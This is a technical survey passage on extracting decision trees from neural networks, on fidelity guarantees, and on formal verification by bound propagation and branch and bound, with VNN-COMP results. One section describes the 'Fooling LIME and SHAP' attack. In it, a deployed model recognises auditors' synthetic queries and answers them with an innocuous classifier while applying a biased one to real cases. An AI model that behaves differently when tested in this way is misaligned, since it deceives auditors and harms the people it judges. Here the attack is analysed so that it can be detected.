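In part of a thesis chapter, Craven asked whether learning theory could guarantee TREPAN's fidelity in advance. Bshouty's result on learning from membership queries, described earlier, comes closest to such a guarantee. Two other results matter because later work builds on the same ideas.

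In 1989 Ehrenfeucht and Haussler proved that an algorithm can efficiently learn decision trees over yes/no features if the trees have a fixed rank. Rank measures how bushy a tree is. A leaf has rank 0, a node whose two subtrees both have rank r has rank r + 1, and any other node has the higher of its subtrees' ranks. A chain of tests, each with a leaf on at least one side, therefore has rank 1 however long it is. A complete tree with d levels of tests has rank d, and the six-node tree of single-feature tests for the background section's perceptron has rank 2. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the rank, and nobody knows beforehand what rank of tree a given network requires.

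Kearns and Mansour published the other result in 1996. They assumed that for every distribution of inputs, some available test predicts the class with an error of at most ½ − γ, which is slightly better than guessing. Under that assumption, slightly modified versions of C4.5 and CART can reach any desired accuracy, because each split gains a little. Craven notes that the analysis extends to TREPAN, but that it does not show that TREPAN learns efficiently. With entropy as the splitting measure, the number of internal nodes in the guarantee is

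(1/ε)^(c · ln(1/ε)/γ²)

where c is a constant. If tests beat guessing by ten points (γ = 0.1), the tolerance is 5% and c is 0.1, this comes to about 10^39 nodes.

Craven left open which assumptions would be enough to prove that TREPAN learns efficiently.

### Trees with a guarantee

TREPAC, the descendant of TREPAN in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, comes with a guarantee that accounts for the search through many trees. The basic argument is short. A tree with disagreement above ε agrees with the model on all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If there are |H| candidate trees, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

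m ≥ (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ)

A tree small enough to read seldom matches a model on every example, so the paper extends the bound to trees that get up to k training examples wrong:

m ≥ (1/ε) · [ln(|H|·(k + 1)·ε^(1−k)/δ) + k] + k

The published formula is wrong when k is 0, because its proof uses the claim that ε is at least ε^j for every j from 0 to k, which fails at j = 0. For two candidate trees, with ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives 14 examples, but a tree with slightly more than 5% disagreement would pass 14 checks 49% of the time. The sample sizes in the experiments are still large enough for the number of trees the paper assumes, because another step in the proof is very conservative when ε is 0.2.

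The paper also assumes that the model is exactly equivalent to one of the candidate trees, which is rarely true of a neural network. The guarantee does not depend on this assumption, because the argument bounds the chance that a bad tree looks good, whatever the model is. Without the assumption, however, there may be no tree with k or fewer errors to find.

The experiments use BERT and RoBERTa, language models that fill in a missing word. The sentences follow the pattern "… was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", and the class is the model's choice between "he" and "she". With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, a tree that meets the conditions has at least 80% fidelity with probability at least 90%. The required sample ranges from 124 sentences for a tree with three internal nodes and no training errors to 546 for one with 18 nodes and up to 15 errors. The trees split mostly on occupation, and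 their most common rule predicts "she" for nurses, in line with an earlier study of the same models.

This guarantee holds but is loose, and the test case does not need it. Five birth periods, nine places and eight occupations make only 360 sentences. Six of the paper's 16 sample sizes are larger than that, and querying each sentence once would give the exact fidelity with certainty.

A fresh test would also need fewer queries. If the finished tree agrees with the model on all of 11 new sentences, that supports the same claim of 80% fidelity with 90% confidence, because 0.8^11 is below 0.1. The search through candidate trees doesn't affect this calculation, since the new sentences played no part in the search. A good tree could fail such a short test, but a few dozen more queries would then show whether it meets the 80% threshold. TREPAC's bound is more useful when few queries are available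 and the same examples have to serve for both training and testing.

TREPAC draws its whole sample at the start, so its deeper nodes have too few examples, the problem TREPAN's queries were meant to solve. The paper leaves TREPAN-style sampling within each leaf to future work, because drawing inputs that satisfy a leaf's conditions changes the distribution the guarantee applies to.

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* samples at each node and proves that, with enough samples, the extracted tree comes close to the ideal tree that unlimited queries would give. For any ε and δ, there is a sample size at which the two trees agree on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes a continuous, bounded distribution and no exact ties between candidate splits, and it does not give the required sample size.

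This theorem is about the tree's stability and does not bound its disagreement with the model. On the perceptron, a greedy tree with one single-feature test agrees with the network on 75% of inputs, and a larger sample only makes the algorithm more likely to produce that tree. Stability also improves slowly as the sample grows. In the paper's diabetes example, ten trees grown from separate samples of 2,000 inputs per split shared 52% of their tests on average, and with 20,000 inputs per split they shared 67%.

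### When the inputs change

Suppose a tree agrees with a network on 95% of a hospital's patients, and the remaining 5% are exactly the patients over 80. If the hospital opens a ward where half of the patients are over 80, fidelity there falls to 50%, though neither model has changed. In general, if no kind of case becomes more than r times as common, the share of disagreements grows by a factor of at most r, which is 10 in this example. Without a limit on r, a fidelity score below 100% on the old population doesn't limit how low fidelity can fall on the new one.

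A proved rule still holds when the distribution of inputs changes, because it covers every input in its region, but the share of cases that the rules cover can change. Thrun's 84.4% is a share of the volume of joint angles, and an arm that works mostly close to the table would be in uncovered configurations far more than 15.6% of the time. The rules also describe the network, which can become less accurate when its inputs change.

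### Models that give tests a different answer

So far the distribution has been wrong by accident. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a model's owner can exploit the difference between real and artificial inputs. Like LIME, SHAP explains single predictions by altering an input and watching the output. In their scenario, a company wants to deploy a biased classifier f, and regulators can query it but cannot look inside. The company deploys a different model e:

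e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

where ψ is a harmless classifier that ignores race or gender.

Slack and colleagues trained a random forest of 100 trees to tell real cases from altered ones, using labelled real cases and copies altered in the way the explanation method alters them. This works because altered cases look unusual. In data on 6,172 defendants from COMPAS, the program that estimates the risk of reoffending, adding random noise to each feature produced points that were clearly separate from the real defendants. They made f as biased as possible, so that it predicted high risk for every African American defendant and for nobody else. They report that LIME and SHAP did not identify the sensitive attribute as important in any test case. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack.

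They did not test TREPAN, but it should be vulnerable in the same way. In the earlier example of five features that always agree in real cases, a model could recognise most of TREPAN's queries by checking whether the five agree. At a node with 100 real cases and 9,900 artificial ones, TREPAN would mostly describe ψ.

Measuring fidelity on real held-back cases, as Craven did, gives some protection. The tree would imitate ψ while the model applied f to those cases, so the auditor would see low fidelity and know that something was wrong. The protection fails if the auditor measures fidelity on further artificial inputs, or if f and ψ agree on most real cases and differ only for a small group.

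If someone trained a single network to behave like e, validity interval analysis could not accept a rule contradicted by a real case in the rule's region, because the calculation uses the weights that produce the biased answers. But the regulators in this scenario do not have the weights. If they received them, they would have to confirm that the weights belong to the model in use.

### What each method asks for

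Interval proofs have other limitations besides requiring every weight and bias. The check fails to confirm some true rules, as on the three-unit network, and Thrun's search left part of the robot arm's space uncovered after 10,000 rules. Every input reaches some leaf of a TREPAN tree, but TREPAN doesn't prove that the network agrees with the leaf's label.

Craven built TREPAN on membership queries partly because he found that earlier methods lacked generality. A membership query works on any classifier, but answering a subset query requires reasoning about the model's internals, so each new type of model needs its own method of proof.

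Scalability was another consideration. Craven and Shavlik pointed out that Thrun could verify M-of-N rules but had no procedure for finding a concise set of them. An attempted proof may be inconclusive, whereas a membership query always gets a definite answer.

Craven also wanted users to be able to trade fidelity for simplicity. A learner can return the best five-node tree it finds, along with an estimate that the tree matches the network, for example, 90% of the time. A rule that has to hold without exception doesn't allow this trade, because if one input in a million breaks it, the rule has to become narrower or longer.

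These are good reasons for someone who wants a readable summary of a network. They matter less to someone who has to show that a robot arm will not hit a table, and who probably has access to the network's weights.

### Proving a tree leaf by leaf

The two methods can work together, with TREPAN proposing rules and interval analysis checking them. Thrun's suggestion of taking conjectures from a decision tree, described in the last section, is close to this. On the perceptron, it works perfectly. TREPAN's two-node tree has three leaves, and each takes one short calculation:

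| Leaf | Net input of the output unit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| x1 false | At most 4 + 4 − 9 = −1 | 0, proved |
| x1 true, at least two of {x2, x3, not x5} hold | At least 4·2 − 7 = 1 | 1, proved |
| x1 true, at most one of them holds | At most 4·1 − 7 = −3 | 0, proved |

The tree therefore matches the perceptron on every input. Trying all 32 inputs would show the same. But if the perceptron had 30 more input units, each with a weight of 0, there would be about 34 billion inputs to try and still only three calculations to do.

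A failed check can also show where a rule is wrong. The one-test tree, which predicts 1 if at least three of {x1, x2, x3, not x5} hold, agrees with the perceptron on 15 of every 16 inputs. Its "false" leaf passes the check. For its "true" leaf, we assume an output of 0 and narrow the intervals, which leaves x1 and x5 between 0 and 0.5, and x2 and x3 between 0.5 and 1. The only yes/no inputs that fit have x1 and x5 false and x2 and x3 true, and these are the exceptions. A split on x1 removes them. Random queries would have revealed that the leaf has exceptions, but someone would still have had to work out what they have in common.

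In a network with hidden units, each check can end in a proof, in a counterexample found by running the network on inputs from the narrowed region, or with neither. An accurate tree would label each leaf with its outcome. Suppose the proved leaves receive 80% of cases, and sampling shows that disagreement in the remaining leaves is below 5%. Overall disagreement is then below 0.2 × 5% = 1%. The 80% is also estimated from samples, so the 1% bound depends on the input distribution, but the proved leaves match the network under any distribution.

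Most of TREPAN's leaves would probably fail an interval check. Craven's thesis reports average fidelities from 89.1% to 97.7% on its six problems, and every tree with less than perfect fidelity had at least one leaf that disagreed with the network on some inputs. Proving those leaves would require splitting them further, perhaps into too many pieces to read.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* separates empirical surrogates, such as TREPAN's trees, from faithful ones, which must equal the original model on every input of interest. Faithfulness is hard to verify even without neural networks, since deciding whether a single decision tree is equivalent to a collection of trees is NP-hard. Queries can establish exact equivalence if they return more than a class. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* shows that an attacker can use counterfactual queries to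 certify that a copy of a tree ensemble is exact. If a query returns the nearest input with a different class, every closer input must have the original class, so the answer works like the reply to a subset query.

### VIPER: verify the tree and use it

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) use an algorithm called VIPER to extract a decision tree from a network that controls something, such as the paddle in a video game. They then prove properties of the tree and use it as the controller in place of the network.

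Unlike TREPAN, VIPER collects its training inputs by running the current tree in the game. It labels the situations that arise with the network's actions, adds them to the data and trains a new tree with CART. After many rounds it keeps the best tree. The training inputs are therefore situations that the trees get into, including ones that the network would have avoided.

It also gives more weight to situations where a mistake matters more. The network, or a function trained with it, estimates the long-run value of each action, and a situation's weight is the difference between the values of the best and worst actions. This addresses a weakness of fidelity that Craven had noticed in his elevator tests, where most disagreements hardly mattered.

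Bastani and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a corridor. The best policy walks left and turns off just before the end to collect a reward of T. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy at every step but one and collects nothing, while a policy that always goes right disagrees at nearly every step and collects almost T from the other end. Measured by agreement, the always-left policy is far better. VIPER's weighting also made the trees smaller on a version of the Atari game Pong, where it needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and the unweighted method needed 7,967.

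In a simplified Pong, the player faces a wall and must never miss the ball. The network had a perfect average score over 50 games, and VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that also scored perfectly. The tree, the ball's movement and the requirement can all be written as linear conditions joined by "and" and "or", so the solver Z3 can search for a starting position from which the tree loses. Z3 found that if the ball starts close to the side of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it.

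Fifty perfect games rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 5.8%, so good play in testing was compatible with this fault. Bastani and colleagues studied the counterexample and found that they could fix the fault either by adding a node at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in that situation or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses, and each check took less than five seconds.

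Their trees were also much easier to analyse than networks. For the Atari game, they computed how far each of five situations could change before the tree chose a different action, which took under three seconds per situation. They also ran Reluplex, a program that checks networks, on a network trained for the comparison. It took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same situations and ran out of time on the fifth after an hour.

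A VIPER tree can be open to proof but too large for people to understand. A person can follow a tree with 31 nodes, but a tree for a simulated running robot needed 9,757, and it scored 4,014 to the network's 4,189. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot work through trees this deep by hand.

### A proof about the tree is not a proof about the network

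The simplified Pong game shows why the tree has to replace the network. Z3 found a losing position for the tree that was not a losing position for the network, and Bastani and colleagues add that they cannot tell whether the network has other losing positions. So neither the fault in the tree nor the proof for the repaired tree is evidence of whether the network has faults.

If the network stays in use, a proof about the tree applies to the network only as far as the two agree, and sampling only estimates that agreement. Suppose we prove that a tree never approves an unsafe movement, and 59 sampled inputs show with 95% confidence that the network disagrees with the tree on less than 5% of inputs from that distribution. We can then conclude, with the same confidence, that the network approves unsafe movements on less than 5% of those inputs.

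The chance of complete agreement also falls as the number of successive decisions grows. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) converts the neural policies of cooperating agents into trees that match them on 97.9% of decisions, and finds that 16 of the 18 properties it checks hold for the result. If disagreements occurred independently, a run of 100 decisions would contain at least one 88% of the time, and after the first one the agents may be in a situation that the checked model would never have reached. The paper acknowledges that its framework verifies an abstraction instead of the neural policies, and only for starting positions like those in training. It recommends monitoring the agents while they run.

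A program can agree with a network on every example in a data set and still differ from it on other inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a method that fits a small network to one component of a language model, writes a short program to imitate it, and uses a solver to check whether the program and the small network agree on every input in a limited domain. In one case, the solver found an input where the component and the small network choose a single quotation mark and the program chooses a double one. The paper ranks this method below building the verified program into the model itself, because the proof covers only the small network and not the component it was fitted to.

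To transfer a property from a tree to the network, we would need to prove that the two agree on every input the property covers, which is the same leaf-by-leaf check. How often that check succeeds depends on how tightly a method can bound the network's outputs.

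## From validity intervals to bound propagation

Since about 2017, researchers in neural network verification have written programs that prove statements about networks with thousands or even millions of weights. The most successful programs use bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs by passing limits through its layers. Gallant's forward test and Thrun's validity interval analysis used a similar method in the 1990s but computed looser limits.

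### The same question in another field

A verification problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The task is to prove that no input in the region produces a forbidden output, or to find an input that does. Thrun's check of a rule is a verification problem in which the region is the set of inputs the rule covers and the forbidden outputs are those that give the opposite class.

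Like validity interval analysis, verification programs still prove a property by assuming its opposite. In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these programs, each problem file describes the counterexamples to a property, and a program proves the property by showing that there are none (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

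The most common problem is robustness, where the program has to prove that the network gives the same class to every image whose pixels differ by at most ε from those of a given image. This is a rule with one condition per pixel, and it covers a tiny part of the input space. Other problems look more like Thrun's rules. In one VNN-COMP benchmark (a set of related problems), each point in a 30-dimensional box represents a sentence, and the program has to determine whether a small classifier gives the class "positive" to every point in the box. Another benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, includes if-then properties in which the predicted remaining life of an aircraft part must stay within a stated range whenever the sensor readings stay within theirs.

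Most of these networks use the ReLU function, max(0, n), where n is a unit's net input, instead of the logistic function that Thrun's used. ReLU also never decreases as n increases, so Thrun's method works on these networks too.

### Intervals as centre and radius

Interval bound propagation describes each range by its centre μ and its radius r, so the range runs from μ − r to μ + r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

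μ' = W·μ + b
r' = |W|·r

where |W| is the matrix W with all its minus signs removed. The squashing function, applied to both ends of the new range, gives the range of activations that goes on to the next layer.

The result is the same as that of Gallant's test, which adds up the lowest and highest contributions of each weight. The new form is much faster on modern hardware because each layer takes only two matrix multiplications. Researchers also use it during training to push networks towards weights that keep the ranges narrow.

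The three-unit network from the section on validity interval analysis has hidden units 0.5 + (x − y)/2, 0.5 + (y − z)/2 and 0.5 + (z − x)/2, and its output is their sum. Each input and each hidden unit has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5, so the computed output interval has centre 1.5 and radius 1.5, a range of 0 to 3. The true output is always 1.5, so the centre is exact and all of the error is in the radius.

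### Substituting before bounding

The input x enters the first hidden unit with weight 0.5 and the third with weight −0.5, so its total effect on the output is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Interval arithmetic instead adds the absolute values, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, because it allows x to take a different value in each hidden unit.

The remedy is to multiply the weights of the two layers together first and put in the ranges of the inputs afterwards. For the three-unit network, x, y and z all cancel and leave 1.5. The methods can be compared by the thresholds t for which they prove the rule "the output is below t":

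| Method | Proves the rule for |
|---|---|
| Intervals (Gallant's test) | t above 3 |
| Validity interval analysis | t above 2.25 |
| Substitution | t above 1.5, which is every t for which the rule is true |

Substitution does better because it keeps the dependencies between hidden units, which separate ranges lose.

Gallant had already used this substitution for a single layer, when he bounded the difference between two goals. Verification programs do the same with the last layer when they compare two classes. They added a way to carry the substitution through layers with squashing functions.

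### When a unit may be on or off

A ReLU unit causes no difficulty if its net input n has a known sign throughout the region. If n is never negative, the activation equals n, and if n is never positive, the activation is 0. Either way the unit is linear and substitution goes straight through it. The difficult units are undecided ones, for which n can be anywhere from a negative number l to a positive number u. Linear relaxation encloses such a unit between two straight lines:

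α·n ≤ max(0, n) ≤ u·(n − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve. The lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1.

CROWN, by Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), and DeepPoly, by Singh and colleagues (2019), use these lines in a backward substitution. To find an upper limit on an output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each activation that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each one that has a negative weight by its lower line.
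3. Substitute the layer's own weights, which leaves a weighted sum of the activations one layer down.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs are left, then put in the least favourable input values.

The lines depend on l and u for every hidden unit, so the program first runs the same procedure on each hidden layer in turn. CROWN also has lines for the logistic function, so it could handle a network like Thrun's.

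The three-unit network is too easy a test, because none of its hidden units is undecided. Suppose we remove the bias of 0.5 from each hidden unit and add a ReLU. The net inputs are now

n1 = (x − y)/2, n2 = (y − z)/2, n3 = (z − x)/2

Each lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and they always add up to 0. The output is the sum of the three activations, which equals half the gap between the largest and smallest inputs, so it never exceeds 0.5.

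With interval propagation, each activation can reach 0.5, so the upper limit on the output is 1.5. Thrun's method lowers this limit to 1. If the output were above 1, each activation would have to be above 0, since the other two can reach only 0.5 each. All three net inputs would then be positive, which is impossible because they add up to 0. For thresholds below 1, his intervals do not narrow, so the method cannot prove a lower limit. With linear relaxation, the upper line of each unit is 0.5·n + 0.25. The three lines add up to 0.5·(n1 + n2 + n3) + 0.75, which equals 0.75 because the net inputs cancel. This is the tightest of the three limits, but it is still above the true maximum of 0.5.

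Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can look for better slopes by gradient ascent and stop at any step. This refinement is called α-CROWN.

### One linear program for the whole network

In 2017 Ehlers described a linear program that covers every layer at once. It contains the weights and biases of all layers as equations. For each undecided unit with activation h, it also has three conditions, which form a triangle:

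h ≥ 0, h ≥ n, h ≤ u·(n − l)/(u − l)

Each of Thrun's linear programs covers one layer of weights. The whole-network program fixes the main fault of his method by keeping the equations that link hidden units to each other, but it only approximates the activation function, which Thrun treats exactly. Suppose a unit's net input lies between −1 and 1 and we learn that its activation is at least 0.3. Thrun's inverse shows that the net input is at least 0.3, while the triangle relaxation shows only that it is at least −0.4.

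Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) write in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* that most efficient verifiers avoid solving this program directly because linear programming solvers are often slow on networks. Backward substitution quickly gives a bound that is never tighter than the one from solving the program with the same l and u, but good slopes bring it close.

In 2019, Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve such programs exactly and find the best bounds that any method can reach when it relaxes each unit separately. These exact solutions closed little of the gap between what fast verifiers could prove and what attacks could refute, a limit they called the "convex relaxation barrier". Better slopes and better solvers therefore cannot remove most of the looseness.

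The small network above is an example of this barrier. The whole-network program also gives 0.75, which it reaches when x, y and z are all equal, so that every net input is 0. The triangle then lets each unit have an activation of 0.25, although the real activation is 0. The program only partly repairs the fault in Thrun's method, because the triangles still leave out how the squashing functions of different units constrain each other. Some verifiers add cutting planes, which are extra linear conditions that link several units. The more general remedy is to split the problem.

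### Branch and bound

A branch-and-bound verifier first tries to prove the property for the whole region. If the bound is too loose, the verifier picks an undecided unit and splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input n is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. The unit is linear in each case, so the bounds get tighter. The verifier repeats this on every case it cannot yet prove.

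Suppose we want to prove that the small network's output is below 0.6. Splitting on n1 alone does not help, since both halves still have a limit of 0.75. Splitting each half on n2 settles the two cases where n1 and n2 have the same sign, with a limit of 0.5. The other two cases also need a split on n3, after which no unit is undecided and the limit is exactly 0.5. The proof therefore takes six cases in total.

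This makes the check complete for ReLU networks, apart from rounding. With k undecided units there are at most 2^k cases. Once every unit has a fixed sign, the network is linear and a linear program gives an exact answer. The number of cases can be enormous, but in a small region most units have a fixed sign from the start.

Thrun's second search is already a branch and bound. It starts from "every input has class C" and divides whatever it cannot prove. But it splits only the input ranges, so it never finishes when a slanted boundary between classes runs through the region. A verifier has only finitely many hidden units to split, and it can stop at the first counterexample. Thrun keeps the pieces as rules, whereas a verifier discards them once all of them are proved.

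The program that has won every VNN-COMP from 2021 to 2025 is α,β-CROWN, from a team based at the University of Illinois. The β refers to its way of using the splits. In a case where n1 is at least 0, the term β·n1 is never negative for any β of 0 or more. The highest output in that case is therefore at most the highest value of

output + β·n1

over the whole region, and backward substitution can bound this sum like any other. The program looks for the best β by gradient ascent, on graphics processors that work on many cases in parallel.

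The order of the splits strongly affects the number of cases. Davis et al. (2026) tested lookahead, in which a verifier tries several candidate splits and compares the resulting bounds before choosing one. Lookahead consistently sped up the verifiers α,β-CROWN and Marabou.

### Why no fast method proves every true rule

Katz and colleagues, who wrote the verifier Reluplex, proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method that always decided whether a region contains a counterexample would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, including satisfiability.

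A VNN-COMP benchmark by Edoardo Manino illustrates the connection by turning logical formulas into networks. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "a, or not b, or c", all of which must hold. With true coded as 1 and false as 0, the hidden unit max(0, b − a − c) is 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. If the first output is 1 minus the sum of all the clause units, it equals 1 only if every clause holds.

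Because the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, the network has a second output to exclude those values. This output is the sum of the smaller of v and 1 − v over all inputs v, with two ReLU units computing each term, so it is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1. A set of input values that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 is then a solution of the formula. Proving that no such set exists proves that the formula has no solution.

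Interval bound propagation and CROWN always run in polynomial time, so they must leave some true rules unproved unless P = NP. The same holds for Thrun's method if it stops after a modest number of rounds. A better design could have proved more rules than his did, but not all of them quickly.

Finding rules is hard, as is checking them. Golea showed in 1996 that extracting the smallest set of conjunctive rules equivalent to a trained network is intractable in the worst case. Measuring the region the rules have to cover may be harder still. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) point out that provable methods for computing the region of inputs that leads to a given output run into a #P-hard problem. #P problems count solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

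### Reasoning back from the output

Thrun's backward phase used the assumption about the output to narrow the ranges of the hidden units and inputs. The first generation of bound propagation had no equivalent step and computed its bounds on the hidden units from the input region alone.

Kotha and colleagues added the missing part in an algorithm called INVPROP. They treat the forbidden output the way β-CROWN treats a split, as a condition with a multiplier. The perceptron from the background section serves as an example. With x1 and x2 true, its net input is 1 + 4·x3 − 4·x5. Suppose the output is 0, so the net input is at most 0. Adding any positive multiple of the net input to x5 then cannot make it larger, so

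x5 ≥ x5 + γ·(1 + 4·x3 − 4·x5) for any γ ≥ 0

With γ = 0.25, the right-hand side becomes 0.25 + x3, which is at least 0.25. Thrun's linear program finds the same lower limit on x5, but this derivation needs no linear programming solver.

Their paper also includes a small network on which the two methods can be compared. It has one input v between −2 and 2, hidden units max(0, v) and max(0, v + 1), and an output equal to their sum. The problem is to find the values of v for which the output lies between 1 and 1.02. The exact answer is 0 to 0.01.

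Thrun's method gets close. Neither hidden unit can exceed 1.02, so v + 1 is at most 1.02 and v is at most 0.02. The first hidden unit is then at most 0.02, so the second must be at least 0.98, and v is at least −0.02. The intervals do not change after that.

A program that relaxes both layers together can narrow this range further. The second unit is always on in this range, so the output is v + 1 plus the first unit. The first unit is at least v, so 2v + 1 is at most 1.02 and v is at most 0.01. The first unit's upper line, 0.5·(v + 0.02), gives a lower limit on v of about −0.0067. Recalculating the line for each narrower range raises this limit to −0.0025, then −0.0011, approaching 0.

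As in Thrun's method, repeated rounds help because each limit depends on limits in both earlier and later layers. On one control problem, Kotha and colleagues report that repeated tightening shrank the computed region by four orders of magnitude. However, the running time grows with the square of the network's depth, while that of ordinary forward verification grows in proportion to depth.

INVPROP did best on problems that ask directly which inputs lead to a bad output. For a simulated vehicle in two dimensions, an earlier method based on linear programs enclosed the dangerous starting states in a region about 4,000 times too large. INVPROP's region was 1.46 times too large and took 18 seconds instead of 43. (For a simulated quadrotor, the paper claims an improvement of 257 times, but the volumes it prints, 0.064 and 0.0000249, differ by a factor of about 2,570.)

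In robustness verification, where the input region is already small, output constraints helped only modestly. On four networks that classify handwritten digits, α,β-CROWN proved 149 of 200 properties without them and 154 with them. The main difference from DeepSRGR, which uses output constraints through a linear programming solver as Thrun did, was speed. DeepSRGR took between 781 and 8,960 seconds per property on average, and α,β-CROWN with INVPROP took between 1 and 9.

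Other verifiers use related ideas. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues use linear constraints to cut away parts of a region during branch and bound, and the technique is now part of α,β-CROWN. CORA, a verifier from Munich, repeatedly shrinks the input region around the inputs that could still be unsafe.

The preimage of an output is the set of inputs that lead to it. INVPROP computes a region that contains the whole preimage, which shows where any counterexamples must be. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska also compute regions inside the preimage. Every input in such a region gives the required output, so each region is a rule in Thrun's sense. The method of Marzari and colleagues is closer to TREPAN. It grows randomised decision trees to propose regions, refines the regions by drawing more samples, and gives statistical guarantees instead of proofs.

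| Earlier method | In verification today | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gallant's forward ranges | Interval bound propagation | Same ranges, computed as matrix products |
| Gallant's difference between two goals | Backward substitution | Continues through all layers |
| Thrun's linear program for each layer | Linear relaxation of the whole network | Keeps links between units, blurs each squashing function |
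| Thrun's backward phase | INVPROP | Multipliers replace the solver |
| Thrun's splitting of conjectures | Branch and bound | Splits hidden units as well as inputs |

### Did verifiers inherit these ideas?

The evidence suggests that bound propagation did not descend from validity interval analysis, despite their close resemblance. Kotha and colleagues' paper is the most likely place for a reference to Thrun, since its subject is output constraints, but it does not cite him. It does cite older attempts to invert networks, by Kindermann and Linden in 1990 and by Saad and Wunsch in 2007, and dismisses them as too slow. The second is titled "Neural network explanation using inversion", so Kotha and colleagues cited work close to the rule-extraction literature but not validity interval analysis itself. The VNN-COMP 2025 report does not cite Thrun either, though a competition report has little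 reason to cover history.

The order of events also suggests rediscovery. Thrun's method depends on the assumption about the output, and without it his forward phase is only Gallant's test. If the founders of verification had worked from his paper, they would probably have used output constraints from the start. But they began around 2017 with forward bounds, and Kotha and colleagues cite a 2021 paper for the use of output constraints in robustness verification.

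Many of the founders wanted to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the predicted class. Others came from software verification and brought its solvers. Both groups could use interval arithmetic and linear programming, which are older than rule extraction. Two reference lists are not enough to rule out an indirect link, but independent rediscovery is more likely.

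### What verifiers can prove now

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025, and seven finished. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best programs are converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. The main track had 16 benchmarks, which add up to 2,699 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of them (95%) by proof or counterexample. But 1,080 come from the sentence benchmark, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters.

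The picture varies more from one benchmark to the next:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| CORA (small images) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 180 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
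| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
| VGGNet-16 (images) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

The difficulty of a problem depends on more than network size. The largest network, VGGNet-16, has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger of the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved a higher share of its problems. There are only 18 VGGNet-16 problems, though, and some change only a single pixel. The transformers are hard because they contain products and other functions that straight lines enclose poorly. This is true even though their designers shrank them to two or three layers and simplified one of their operations. They classify only about 60% of images correctly.

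The designers also filtered some benchmarks. For the transformers, they removed problems that a simple CROWN-like method could prove and those where an attack found a counterexample. The remaining problems are harder than a random selection, so 62.5% probably understates how often the program succeeds on such networks.

Memory limits the size of network that a verifier can handle. Duong's *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* describes a system that cuts a network into parts and verifies them one after another, with assumptions about the activations at each cut. On 7 networks and 140 properties, it proved nearly seven times as many properties as the best existing verifiers. Like Thrun's method, which analysed layers separately, the system passes limits between the parts and refines them over repeated rounds to avoid losing too much precision at the cuts.

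ACAS Xu is the closest parallel to Thrun's robot arm. Both have five inputs, but each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, while Thrun's network had five. When Katz and colleagues first verified the ACAS Xu networks, the times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three programs each solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN typically took about eight seconds per problem, including six seconds of start-up time.

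A seventh competition took place in Lisbon in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers again ran every program themselves on standard hardware.

### Wrong proofs

A sound method can still produce a false proof if its implementation has a bug or mishandles rounding. A 2025 benchmark tested for this with 50 problems, each with a counterexample that the designers had hidden from ordinary attacks. The verifier NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the 50 properties as proved, and CORA wrongly reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its team had designed the benchmark.

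The competition scored these answers in two ways. Under the strict scoring, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property with no tolerance when the organisers reran it, and NeuralSAT and CORA received points for their false proofs. The second scoring allowed a tolerance of one millionth and penalised both tools. The organisers had introduced the tolerance because some counterexamples gave different outputs on different hardware.

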